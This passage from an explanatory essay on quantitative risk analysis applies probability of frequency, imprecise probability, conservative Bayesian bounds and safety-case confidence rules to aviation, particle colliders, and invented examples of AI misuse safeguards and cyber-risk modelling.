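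They also separate two ideas that are both called "probability". A frequency is the result of repeated trials and is measurable, at least in principle. They use "probability" to mean a degree of confidence. To give it a fixed meaning, they imagine a basket of coupons numbered 1 to 1,000. Someone who is as confident of an event as of drawing a number no higher than 632 gives the event a probability of 0.632. Because this definition works for events that happen only once, they reject the complaint that analysts cannot use probability when data are scarce, and argue that this is the very situation probability is meant for.

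An analyst can state a probability for an unknown frequency, which Kaplan and Garrick call "probability of frequency". In their list of triplets, a distribution *p*ᵢ(φᵢ) over the unknown frequency φᵢ of scenario *i* replaces the single number *p*ᵢ.

For the invented safeguard, suppose the developer gives a probability of 70% to a failure rate of 2%. It gives 20% to a rate of 5%, in case the testers were lucky, and 10% to a rate of 20%, in case attackers all switch to the attack that works. With 200 independent attempts a year and the same 5% chance of success as before, each failure rate has its own risk curve:

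| Failure rate | Probability of this rate | Chance of at least one harmful event in a year | Chance of at least two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 70% | 18% | 2% |
| 5% | 20% | 39% | 9% |
| 20% | 10% | 87% | 60% |
| Weighted average | | 29% | 9% |

The average failure rate is 4.4%, more than twice the best estimate, mainly because of the 10% chance that attackers switch. The bottom row alone gives a decision-maker the chance of harm in the coming year. The rows above it also show how much that estimate could change with further investigation, since the developer may find out which row applies. The table therefore separates chance from lack of knowledge for a whole risk, as the earlier example did for two coins.

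### Paté-Cornell's six levels

Few organisations analyse every hazard in this much detail. *Uncertainties in risk analysis* (Paté-Cornell, 1996) sorts the ways of treating uncertainty into six levels, numbered 0 to 5. The right-hand column shows each level applied to the invented safeguard.

| Level | What the analyst provides | For the invented safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The hazard, with no estimate of its likelihood | A known attack can get past it |
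| 1 | A worst case | Every attempt gets past it |
| 2 | A plausible upper bound | A failure rate of 20% |
| 3 | A best estimate | A failure rate of 2% |
| 4 | A single risk curve | A 29% chance of at least one harmful event in a year, and 9% of at least two |
| 5 | A family of risk curves | Three separate curves, with probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10% |

Level 0 is enough if a developer can easily block the known attack without annoying legitimate users. The higher levels are useful when a hazard is hard to remove or when the developer has to compare the remaining risk with a limit. The averaging needed for level 4 discards information about what the developer does not know, which only level 5 keeps.

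AI developers' published safety frameworks are mostly near the bottom of this scale. As Murray and colleagues point out, the frameworks set thresholds for what a model can do but not for the resulting risk.

### When no single distribution is justified

Even level 5 requires numbers that a developer may have no good way to choose. In the example, the developer assigned a 10% probability to all attackers switching to the attack that works. The 200 test attempts provide almost no evidence for that figure, and a colleague could reasonably have chosen 2% or 25%.

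The developer could instead use a set of distributions. Suppose it can justify only that the probability of a switch is between 0 and 30%, and it keeps the probabilities of the other two failure rates in the same proportion as before. The average failure rate is then between about 2.7% and 7.9%, and the expected number of harmful events is between 0.27 and 0.79 a year. Readers can see how much the result depends on a figure that nobody could justify, but they no longer get a single answer.

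Engineers use the same idea for physical quantities. In one version of the ammonia example, Abrahamsson assumed that wind speed follows a bell curve whose average is between 4.5 and 5.5 metres a second and whose standard deviation is between 1.0 and 1.3. He then calculated with bounds that enclose every such curve. *Operational Research* (2023) describes such sets of curves as a way to handle risks whose probabilities are unknown. Theorists call the general approach imprecise probability.

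Imprecise probability is not yet common in everyday risk management. Kutej and Rass (2026), in *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management*, searched about 370 candidate publications and found that ordinary probabilistic methods still dominate. They left imprecise probability out of their main classification because their review covered methods in common operational use. They also distinguish a deeper kind of ignorance, in which analysts cannot even give a plausible range, so a set of distributions does not help.

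### The dispute over ignorance

Whether a developer should ever use more than one distribution is an old disagreement. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, illustrates it with a die. (Lohn works at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, or CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, and "p(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.)

Someone has seen only three of the die's six faces. One has a star and two are blank. What is the chance of rolling a star? Lohn gives three answers:

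- **1/6**, counting only the face known to have a star. This is the "Belief" in a star, meaning the strength of the evidence for it.
- **4/6**, counting every face that could have a star. This is its "Plausibility", meaning what remains after removing the evidence against it.
- **1/3**, if the hidden faces are like the ones already seen. This is a probability.

The gap between Belief and Plausibility comes from the three hidden faces. If they were all turned over, the three answers would be the same. Lohn argues that ignorance is the main form of uncertainty about AI catastrophes and that a single probability hides it. In one study, a group concerned about AI put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 25%, and a group of sceptics put it at 0.1%. Lohn shows that both groups could have the same Belief in catastrophe, 0.05%, and differ only in how much evidence they see against it and how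 much they think is unknown. The study did not include questions that would show whether this was true.

A Bayesian would reply that the die needs no new concepts. A bet on one roll depends only on the overall probability of a star, which an analyst can calculate from a prior for the hidden faces. If each hidden face independently has a 1/2 chance of having a star, the overall probability is 1/6 + 3/6 × 1/2 = 5/12, or about 42%. The same prior also gives probabilities of 1/8, 3/8, 3/8 and 1/8 that the die has one, two, three or four stars in total, which is an example of Kaplan and Garrick's probability of frequency. The analyst can update these probabilities if someone turns over another face.

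Defenders of imprecise probability ask where that prior came from. If the Bayesian instead starts by treating every proportion of stars as equally likely and updates on the three visible faces, each hidden face has a 2/5 chance of a star, and the answer is about 37%. With Lohn's rule, it is 33%. Kaplan and Garrick maintain that two rational people with the same evidence must assign the same probabilities, but the visible faces give them no basis for choosing among these three answers.

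The choice can affect what people do. Suppose a bet on the next roll costs $1 and pays $2.50 for a star. The bet is worth taking only if the probability of a star is above 40%, so an analyst who starts from 42% accepts it, and one who starts from 37% or 33% declines. An analyst who uses the whole range from 1/6 to 4/6 finds that the average result could be anywhere between a loss of 58 cents and a gain of 67 cents. That range represents the evidence honestly, but the analyst still has to accept or decline the bet. Bayesians argue that either decision amounts to treating the probability as above or below 40%, so it is better to choose a probability openly and explain it.

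Many people treat known and unknown odds differently. In one experiment, people could draw from an urn with 50 yellow balls out of 100, or from a second urn of 100 balls that they knew only had at least 10 yellow ones. If every number from 10 to 100 is equally likely, the second urn offers a 55% chance of yellow, yet most people chose the first. A Bayesian would call that a mistake if yellow wins the prize and the numbers are in fact equally likely. A defender of imprecise probability would say that nobody has a reason to assume they are, and that caution about unknown odds is reasonable.

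Belief and Plausibility values depend on how analysts classify what experts leave unsaid. Lohn imagines two independent experts who are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. If analysts treat the rest of each expert's judgement as ignorance, the combined Belief is 32%. If they treat it as evidence against a catastrophe, the combined Belief is 3% or 4%, depending on the rule for combining the judgements. Lohn considers this variation an important shortcoming and doesn't claim that the method is more accurate than probability. The method is meant to improve communication, and Lohn recommends that analysts still ask experts for a probability, but also ask separately how strong the evidence is for the outcome and how strong it is against it.

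A Bayesian can accept that advice. The more serious disagreement is over what a developer should do when release is acceptable under some probability distributions in its set but not others. In the safeguard example, the expected number of harmful events is between 0.27 and 0.79 a year, so the developer faces this problem if it has decided to accept no more than 0.5. It then needs a further rule to choose, such as judging each option by the least favourable distribution in the set.

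A set of probabilities can also be so wide that evidence has no effect on it. Suppose the developer does not rule out any probability, from 0 to 100%, that attackers will all switch to the attack that works. Under Bayes' rule, a test result cannot change a probability of exactly 0 or 100%, so if the result is possible whether or not the attackers all switch, the range after testing is still 0 to 100%. The developer therefore has to exclude some probabilities by judgement before it can learn anything from testing.

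With the narrower range of 0 to 30%, the developer can learn from evidence. Suppose it invites outside attackers to choose their own methods and share what works. If real attackers would all switch to the successful attack, the exercise would reveal this 80% of the time, and it would never give a false alarm. If the exercise shows no such switch, the top of the range falls from 30% to 0.3 × 0.2 ÷ (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7), or about 8%, and the expected number of harmful events is between 0.27 and 0.40 a year. This is below the limit of 0.5 for every distribution in the set, so the developer can decide without settling which distribution is right.

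## Allowing for the chance that the safety argument is mistaken

In the last example, the developer could release its model because the expected number of harmful events stayed below its limit under every distribution it considered. But the developer might have overlooked a possibility or miscalculated, in which case the true figure could be higher than any of its estimates. It can allow for this by assigning a probability to its argument being wrong.

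### A bound with two terms

Aviation regulators want catastrophic failures to be rarer than about one in a billion flight hours. No test programme can confirm this in advance, so they accept the claim that an aircraft meets the target based on a thorough design and checking process. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, point out that such claims sometimes prove wrong after approval, as with the Boeing 737 MAX. They work out what risk a passenger should expect in a new type of aircraft, given that possibility.

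Each flight is a demand, meaning one occasion on which the system could fail. An assessor is considering the claim that the probability of failure per demand is at most qL (L for "low"). She gives the claim a probability of at least pL of being true. If it is false, she is sure only that the probability of failure is no higher than qH (H for "high"). Whatever the truth, the overall probability of failure on the next demand is:

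**P(failure) = P(claim true) × P(failure given claim true) + P(claim false) × P(failure given claim false)**

The two conditional probabilities are at most qL and qH. Because qH is the larger, the total is highest when the claim is as doubtful as the assessor allows, with a probability of exactly pL. This gives the bound:

**P(failure on the next demand) ≤ pL·qL + (1 − pL)·qH**

She cannot lower it without further evidence, because her stated beliefs allow the failure probability to be exactly qL if the claim is true and exactly qH if it is false. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues had already proved this for qH = 1 in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011). Reasoning from the least favourable prior that fits an assessor's stated beliefs is called conservative Bayesian inference.

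The first row below is the 2024 paper's own example, and the others change one value at a time.

| qL | pL | qH | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁹ | 99% | 10⁻³ | 1.0001 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10⁻¹² | 99% | 10⁻³ | 1.0000 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10⁻⁹ | 99.9% | 10⁻³ | 1.001 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 10⁻⁹ | 99% | 10⁻⁴ | 1.001 × 10⁻⁶ |

The designers claimed one failure in a billion flights, but the assessor can rely only on a rate of one in 100,000. Making the claim a thousand times stricter lowers her bound on the failure rate by about 0.01%, while raising her confidence in the claim from 99% to 99.9% cuts the bound to a tenth. Rushby (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, similarly describes the purpose of extra assurance work on software as making assessors more confident of one fixed claim, that the software has no faults, instead of supporting ever smaller failure rates.

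Engineers sometimes try to avoid the calculation by claiming less than they believe, such as treating 10⁻³ as a certain upper bound when they are 99% confident that a failure probability is below 10⁻⁵. The 2011 paper shows that this isn't cautious enough when nothing limits the damage if they are wrong. With qH = 1, the bound is about 10⁻², ten times higher than they assumed. To justify 10⁻³ in this way, they would need 99.91% confidence that the failure probability is below 10⁻⁴.

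The bound is an upper limit, not a best estimate. Slides by Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2023), *New systems, inevitable doubt, actual risk*, put the real risk anywhere between about zero and the bound. The bound also applies only to the next flight, because a hidden flaw, like the trick coin's bias, would affect every flight. If there is a 1% chance that every flight carries a risk of 1 in 1,000, the chance of two or more accidents in 1,000 flights is about 1 in 380. If each flight instead carried an independent risk of 1 in 100,000, that chance would be about 1 in 20,000.

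### Fallback claims

Designers can also lower the bound by limiting the damage if the main claim is false. Suppose that, in that case, a second layer of protection has a 90% probability of holding the risk to 10⁻⁵ per demand, and that the risk is otherwise at most 10⁻³ as before. The bound becomes:

**0.99 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.01 × (0.9 × 10⁻⁵ + 0.1 × 10⁻³) ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁶**

This is nearly as good as raising pL to 99.9%, although the fallback claim is 10,000 times weaker than the main one and the assessor is much less sure of it. The 90% must be the probability that the second layer works *when the first claim has failed*. If the same mistake could defeat both layers, that probability might be only 50%, and the bound would be about 5 × 10⁻⁶.

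In *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, Strigini (2025) observes that safety analyses often already contain the material for such fallback claims. This material would be superfluous if the main claim were certain, but regulators like to see it, and he thinks they are right to.

At Britain's Sizewell B nuclear reactor, a second layer of protection helped make a weaker safety claim acceptable. The designers planned a software-based protection system that would fail on at most one demand in 10,000. According to the 2011 paper, experts could not agree that the evidence supported this figure with enough confidence. A review of the whole plant then found that a rate of one in 1,000 would be enough, partly because the simpler hardware backup could support a stronger claim. The regulators accepted the weaker figure, and extensive testing after licensing supported it.

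### The same reasoning about particle colliders

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, reached a similar formula by studying fears that a particle collider might destroy the Earth. They write *X* for the catastrophe and *A* for the statement that the safety argument is sound:

**P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)**

A safety report provides only the first of these quantities, P(*X* given *A*). If that probability is one in a billion, but a reader thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is flawed, the total probability of catastrophe is just over one in a million.

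Ord and colleagues discuss the case of the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in the United States. Some people feared that it could create "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that might convert the whole planet into more of itself. Physicists used an argument of about 30 steps to calculate that the risk was below 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year of operation. Ord and colleagues note that if each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the calculated risk.

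The collider had been running for five years when two other researchers, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom, found a gap in the argument. It relied partly on the fact that natural collisions had not destroyed the Earth, but nobody would be alive to notice if they had. After correcting for this, they put the risk below 10⁻¹² a year, so the conclusion that the risk was tiny was still correct even though the argument for it was flawed.

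The physicists also made a mistake in presenting their result. They called it "safe" to run the collider for 500 million years, but a yearly risk of 2 × 10⁻⁹ adds up to one expected catastrophe over that period. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) compares this to calling a house on a floodplain safe for 100 years when a flood comes about once a century.

The safety report for a later machine, the Large Hadron Collider, in effect used a series of fallback arguments about black holes. Several theories predict that any black hole the machine created would decay at once. If it did not, natural collisions would already have revealed any danger unless the black hole could quickly shed its electric charge, which current physics suggests it could not. And if black holes could do that and also consume the Earth quickly, they would have destroyed dense stars that astronomers still observe.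 Ord and colleagues praise this structure because each argument covers part of the risk left by the one before. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote the report, spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ at a conference. In the two-term formula, such a figure is no more reassuring than 10⁻¹² unless it comes with more confidence in the argument.

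In their formulas, Ord and colleagues divide the possibilities by whether the safety argument is sound, and Bishop and colleagues by whether its claim is true. A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion, as in the strange-matter case, so the claim is at least as likely to be true as the argument is to be sound. An assessor can therefore use the probability that the argument is sound as a cautious estimate of pL.

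Ord and colleagues add a way to look for mistakes by separating the theory behind an argument, the model built from it and the calculations. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old was too low because the theory of his day did not include radioactivity. In the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, designers who understood the physics left one reaction out of their model, and the bomb released 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. Bishop and colleagues add a strict upper limit that requires only a ceiling on the damage if the claim is false, not an estimate of the likely damage. They can also update that limit as a system operates safely, although a new system has no operating experience.

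### A claim that a model cannot help

A developer that claims its model cannot give meaningful help with building a weapon has to turn "meaningful" into a number before it can use the bound. Suppose, again with invented numbers, it claims that even without safeguards the model's help would turn at most one serious attempt in a million into a success. With 200 serious attempts a year, that would be one harmful event in 5,000 years.

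Now suppose the developer is 90% confident of the claim, and if it is wrong, the model's help could make up to 5% of attempts succeed. The bound per attempt is 0.9 × 10⁻⁶ + 0.1 × 0.05, or about 0.005, which is about one event a year. This average combines a 90% chance of almost no harm with a 10% chance of up to ten events a year. If the developer instead claimed with 90% confidence that the model gives no help at all, the bound would still be about one event a year, and the developer would probably be less confident of this stronger claim. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) describes the same trade-off for a claim that a system poses no cyber risk.

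The developer can add a fallback claim about the safeguards. Suppose that, if the model can help after all, there is an 80% probability that the safeguards fail against at most 2% of attempts. If that claim holds, at most 0.02 × 0.05, or one attempt in 1,000, would succeed. Adding the claim lowers the bound to about 0.22 events a year, below the developer's limit of 0.5 in the earlier examples.

The bound depends heavily on whether the two claims could fail together. A team that underestimated the model's abilities because it made little effort to bring them out may have made equally little effort to attack the safeguards. If the safeguards then have only a 50% chance of holding, the bound is about 0.51 and the model no longer meets the limit. A developer that waited to test the safeguards thoroughly until it found a dangerous capability would be even worse off, because it would have no evidence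 that the safeguards work when it needed them.

### Where the numbers could come from

One natural way to estimate pL is from the track record of similar claims. For scientific arguments, Ord and colleagues use retractions. One study estimated that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many serious mistakes never lead to a retraction, so the true rate of flawed arguments is probably higher. Scientists also tend to understate their uncertainty. *Not Normal* (Bailey, 2017) compared 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities and found that disagreements of five standard deviations were up to 100,000 times more common than a simple reading of the stated uncertainties would suggest.

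These figures concern papers and measurements, not claims that a product is safe. Bishop and colleagues call on companies and regulators to study how often safety claims have been wrong, and how badly. In 2025, Strigini listed as future work an analysis of Airworthiness Directives, the orders that require fixes to aircraft already in service. Outsiders have fewer safety claims to check for AI. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers do not currently give customers safety cases for their general-purpose models. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

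Spaceflight and nuclear power offer some evidence of how wrong a claim can be, which bears on qH. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014), in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, compared calculated risks with later experience:

- **Space Shuttle.** Before the 25th flight, the risk of losing the crew was about five times what a detailed analysis at the time would have found. Actual predictions could be much further off. In 1982, a consultancy relying on engineering judgement put the risk between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 per flight, but later analysis put it at about 1 in 12 for the first flight.
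- **Nuclear reactors.** A major American study predicted one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years. The world had three in about 15,000, four times the predicted rate. With so few accidents, luck could explain part of the gap, since the predicted rate would produce three or more about 4% of the time.
- **Launch vehicles.** In the early flights of the Soviet Molniya and Soyuz rockets, the total risk was about ten times the risk from known causes. For the American Delta rocket, which used improved versions of parts from an earlier rocket, the two were about equal.

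If false claims were never more than ten times too optimistic, the doubt would hardly matter. In the aircraft example, qH would be 10⁻⁸ and the bound would be about 1.1 × 10⁻⁹, close to the original claim. But the small ratios seen in spaceflight come partly from the kind of system studied. A rocket with a calculated risk of 1 in 50 can be at most 50 times worse than calculated, while a claim of one in a billion can be wrong by a factor of a million. An AI developer that claims almost no risk should therefore not use a factor of five or ten from spaceflight. It could instead base an upper limit on evidence from outside its own tests, such as how often attackers would succeed with advice from a human expert, although a future model might help them more than an expert could.

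Independent review can raise pL if the reviewers have a fair chance of finding a mistake. Suppose they would find a serious flaw 60% of the time if the developer's weapon claim is false, and would never raise a false alarm if it is true. If they find nothing, the 10% doubt about the claim falls, by Bayes' rule, to 0.1 × 0.4 ÷ (0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9), or about 4%. The bound that doesn't count on the safeguards then drops from one event a year to about 0.43. If the reviewers worked only from the developer's own test results, they might find the flaw 20% of the time, and finding nothing would lower the bound only to about 0.82.

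For the rest, the developer must rely on judgement. The 2011 paper warns that experts are very poor at estimating extreme probabilities, which is a reason to ask them about a 5% or 10% doubt instead of a one-in-a-billion risk. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that rough expert judgements are unavoidable when someone must choose and doing nothing is itself one of the options. The engineers who warned against launching the Space Shuttle Challenger also had to judge the risk without large trials.

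### The objection that the numbers are invented

A critic can object that the doubt and the ceiling are both invented, so their product is too. In the aircraft example, an assessor might reasonably choose a pL from 90% to 99.9% and a qH from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻². The bound then ranges from about 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻³, a factor of 10,000. A developer that wants to release its model could choose values that bring the bound below its limit. In the slides for their 2024 paper, Bishop and colleagues acknowledge that leaving doubt out of the formal claim may prevent some forms of corruption, though they think it encourages others.

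The usual defence is that an analyst who leaves out the second term has in effect set it to zero. Benjamin and colleagues argue similarly that omitting a safety margin means assuming that unknown and underappreciated risks are small. Zero would be right only if the claim were certain or if nothing could go wrong when it was false, and the engineering record makes both hard to believe. Even the most favourable values in the aircraft example give a bound about 100 times the claimed risk. But this defence only rules out zero, and does not show that 99% is a better choice than 99.9%, so it cannot justify a decision that depends on the difference.

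A developer can avoid some of the arbitrariness by working backwards from its risk limit, as Ord and colleagues do for the Large Hadron Collider. They suppose, for illustration, that society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from a machine that might kill 6.5 billion people. Even if the safety argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the probability of disaster given a flaw would have to be below about 0.15% to stay within that limit. They would not accept a probability that low without a further argument.

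In the weapon example, a limit of 0.5 events a year across 200 attempts allows a risk of 0.0025 per attempt. If up to 5% of attempts would succeed when the claim is false, the developer needs to be about 95% confident in the claim. If half would succeed, the developer needs to be about 99.5% confident. Reviewers can then discuss whether the evidence supports that much confidence, which is easier than judging a bound whose inputs the developer chose.

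Critics have also worried that this reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil will not end the world. Ord and colleagues answer that, without a plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to end it, so the two risks cancel. An AI model, however, could plausibly contribute to harm from weapons, and withholding the model does not create an equal risk of the same harm.

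They also apply the formula to their own paper. Suppose there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and that readers should accept a safety report's risk estimate of one in a billion. The remaining 10% chance that the right figure is one in a million still raises the estimate to about one in 10 million, 100 times the report's figure. The correction matters much less when the stated risk is already high. If a developer estimates a 10% chance of harm, an extra one in a million from a flawed argument makes no practical difference, but a flaw that could raise the chance to 50% would still matter.

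## Combining many uncertain judgements into one estimate

The two-term bound requires a developer to say how confident it is in a broad claim, such as that its model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Narrower questions, such as whether the company would notice a new kind of attack within a day, are easier to judge. In a safety case, the developer arranges its answers as steps in an argument and can then calculate how likely the conclusion is to be true. In a quantitative risk model, it arranges them as steps in an attack and calculates how much harm to expect.

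### A safety case for cyber misuse

Safety cases were formally introduced in Britain's nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, and engineers now write them for cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings. The writer of a safety case starts with the claim that the system is safe enough and divides that claim into smaller ones until evidence can support each one directly.

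*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* applies this method to the misuse of an AI model for cyber attacks. Part of the argument concerns kinds of attack that do not exist yet. Nobody can test a model for those, so the argument relies on the developer taking the model offline within seven days if a new kind of attack appears. In this hypothetical example, three claims support the seven-day limit:

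- **Detection.** Monitoring detects every new kind of attack within one day.
- **Revision.** The developer updates its safety case within five days of detection.
- **Shutdown.** The developer takes the model offline within one day of learning that the safety claim is no longer true.

Even if all three claims are true, the total could exceed seven days if staff wait between activities. The safety case therefore includes a "side-claim" that there is no such delay. Each piece of evidence also needs a side-claim. For example, a successful emergency drill supports the shutdown claim only if the drill resembled a real emergency.

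### Defeaters and Assurance 2.0

A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a step or a piece of evidence in a safety case. A reviewer could raise three kinds against the shutdown claim. A rebutting defeater would be evidence against the claim itself, such as a past emergency in which the company took three days to act. An undermining defeater would be a reason to think the records of the drill are unreliable. An undercutting defeater would be a reason to think that even reliable records don't support the claim, because a company might ignore its own procedure when a shutdown would cost it money.

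Assurance 2.0, a method by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, makes the search for defeaters a separate stage. The developer first builds the safety argument and checks its logic. Critics then look for defeaters, and the developer answers them or changes the system. Finally, the developer lists the remaining doubts and decides whether it can accept them. Until the developer has dealt with a defeater, the claim it challenges counts as unsupported, as does every claim that depends on that one.

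*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* recommends that some of the critics come from outside the company, because people who write a safety case want it to succeed. Outside reviewers of a missile defence system once discovered that it could launch a missile by accident. One of those involved attributed the discovery partly to the reviewers not expecting the system to be safe.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* raises the broader objection that the safety cases AI researchers have proposed mostly rely on tests finding nothing wrong with a finished model. Aircraft engineers, by contrast, argue that a plane is safe because of decisions they made throughout its design, and tests are only part of the argument. If many claims in a safety case rely on tests of the finished model, one weakness in the testing could undermine all of them.

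### Multiplying confidences and adding doubts

Once the argument has survived its critics, the developer can assign a probability to each claim. Assurance 2.0 offers two rules for combining them. The product rule assumes that the claims are independent:

**P(all claims true) = P(claim 1) × P(claim 2) × … × P(claim *n*)**

The sum-of-doubts rule adds up the probabilities that each claim is false:

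**P(all claims true) ≥ 1 − [P(claim 1 false) + … + P(claim *n* false)]**

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* assigns illustrative probabilities of 0.6 to the detection claim, 0.9 to the revision claim and 0.8 to the shutdown claim. If the side-claims are certain, the product rule gives 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.432 for the seven-day limit. The sum-of-doubts rule gives 1 − (0.4 + 0.1 + 0.2) = 0.3.

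The difference depends on how the doubts overlap:

| Relation between the doubts | Probability that all three claims are true |
|---|---|
| No two claims can be false together | 0.3 |
| The claims are independent | 0.432 |
| Revision and shutdown fail only when detection also fails | 0.6 |

Adding the doubts therefore gives a safe lower limit, however the claims are related. The sum is exact only in the first row, although the paper describes it as exact when the doubts are independent. The claims in this example are probably related, since the same budget and staff may support monitoring, revision and shutdown.

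The paper also assigns some doubt to the side-claims, which lowers the product to about 0.2. The doubts then add up to more than 1, so the other rule cannot guarantee any confidence, and the paper reports a confidence of 0.

### Why high confidence is hard to reach

The example has seven components: three claims judged on their evidence, a side-claim for each, and the side-claim about delays. To be 95% confident in the seven-day limit, the developer needs about 99.3% confidence in every component. Multiplying 0.993 by itself seven times gives about 0.95, and adding seven doubts of 0.7% gives about 5%, so both rules give nearly the same answer.

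To be 95% confident that seven independent components are all true, a developer would need about 99.3% confidence in each, which it would struggle to justify for a claim about what its executives will do in an emergency. A full safety case is much longer, and with 50 independent components the developer would need about 99.9% confidence in each. The requirement is lower if the doubts overlap. If all seven components were true or false together, 95% confidence in each would be enough, but the developer would have to show that they are related in this way.

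Under both rules, a more careful argument can receive a lower score. If a developer writes down a hidden assumption and gives it a 95% probability, its argument scores lower than if it had never mentioned the assumption. Assurance 2.0 lets assessors raise the score by hand to compensate, but the score then depends more on their judgement. Bloomfield and Rushby themselves attach little significance to the absolute figures and recommend using them for comparisons.

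Comparisons can still help a developer set priorities. In the example, raising the detection claim from 0.6 to 0.9 would raise the product from 0.43 to 0.65, while making the revision claim certain would raise it only to 0.48. The developer should therefore work on detection first, unless improving it would take far more effort.

### Independent lines of argument

A developer can also gain confidence by supporting the same claim in more than one way. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* suggests that two kinds of monitoring could support the detection claim. One would scan criminals' online discussions, and the other would use reports that companies' security teams share. The value of a second piece of evidence follows from Bayes' rule:

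**P(claim given both) ÷ P(claim given the first) = P(second given claim and first) ÷ P(second given first)**

Suppose the first source leaves the developer 60% confident in the detection claim. (Here and in the rest of this section, numbers not attributed to a source are invented.) The second source would give a good result 90% of the time if the claim is true and 30% if it is false. A good result then raises confidence to 0.54 ÷ (0.54 + 0.12), or about 82%. If the second source mostly repeats the first, it might give a good result 95% of the time when the claim is true and 85% when it is false. A good result then raises confidence only to about 63%.

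The same applies to whole arguments. If two arguments for a claim each have a 30% chance of being flawed, and the flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is 9%. If both arguments rely on an assumption that has a 10% chance of being wrong, and their other flaws are independent, that chance rises to about 14%. If a third argument relies on the same assumption, the chance that all three are flawed is still at least 10%.

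### Critics of numerical confidence

Many safety engineers distrust these calculations. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* cites interviews with 19 practitioners, of whom 13 viewed quantitative methods negatively, one viewed them positively, and five gave no clear opinion. Some doubted that anyone could turn qualitative evidence into a single reliable number. The one supporter had used Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of how uncertain quantities depend on each other, and found that experts could give useful probabilities for them.

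The interviews only record opinions, but a review by Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway found weaknesses in the methods. Proponents usually illustrated their methods with examples instead of testing them in experiments or against historical cases, and some methods gave implausible results. Graydon and Holloway concluded that the methods need more validation before anyone uses them to help justify fielding a critical system.

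Bloomfield and Rushby expect Assurance 2.0 to escape this criticism because it assigns probabilities only to arguments that have passed a logical check, and because its rules are conservative. The check prevents some absurd results, but it does not show that 0.6 is a better figure for the detection claim than 0.8, and the sum-of-doubts rule is conservative only if its inputs are right.

### From a scenario to a yearly loss

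A developer with a reliable figure for confidence in a safety claim would still not know how much harm to expect if the claim is false. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) estimate the harm directly in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. Some of them are from SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risk management.

They begin with nine scenarios, each combining a type of attacker, a target and a method. The attackers range from amateurs who send fraudulent emails to the most capable states spying on other governments. In one scenario, which is used again below, a criminal group breaks into small companies, steals and encrypts their data, and demands a ransom.

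For each scenario, the expected yearly loss is a product of four factors:

**loss a year = attackers × attempts per attacker a year × probability of success × damage per success**

Suppose 100 groups each make 50 attempts a year, 2% of the attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $500,000. The expected loss is $50 million a year. If AI raised each of the four factors by half, the loss would be about five times as high, or $253 million. A developer that measured only the effect on the probability of success would miss most of the increase.

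To estimate the probability that an attack succeeds, Murray and colleagues divide it into steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attacker behaviour grouped into 14 tactics, such as gaining access to a network and moving through it. They assume that the attacker must succeed at every step in the scenario. Experts estimate the probability that each step succeeds if the previous one has, and the model multiplies these probabilities.

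The scenarios simplify real attacks. They treat each step as either a success or a failure, but a real attacker may break into a network and leave traces that cause trouble later. The scenarios also leave out improvements in defences, on the grounds that attackers will probably adopt AI faster than defenders.

### How benchmark scores enter

The researchers first estimate each factor for a world in which attackers get no significant help from AI. For this baseline, they use police and industry data, past cases and expert review. Then they ask how each factor would change if attackers had a model with a given level of ability.

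Two benchmarks measure the model's ability. Cybench has 40 security puzzles, ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve each one. BountyBench has 40 real software flaws that a model has to detect, exploit or repair. The experts look at one task and estimate the factor assuming that the model can do that task and all the easier ones.

In the Bayesian network, the benchmark scores are at the top, with arrows to the factors they influence. A user can enter a new score and get a new estimate of harm without consulting the experts again.

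The link between score and factor is a matter of judgement. Neither benchmark tests an AI model's ability to deceive people, for example, although deception is central to some of the scenarios. The risk models also compare only a few levels of ability. The "state of the art" setting reflects October 2025, when the best scores used were 55% on Cybench and 12.5% on BountyBench. The "saturated" setting describes an AI model that can reliably do every task in both benchmarks, and the method cannot distinguish between AI models more capable than that.

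### Nine experts and their uncertainty

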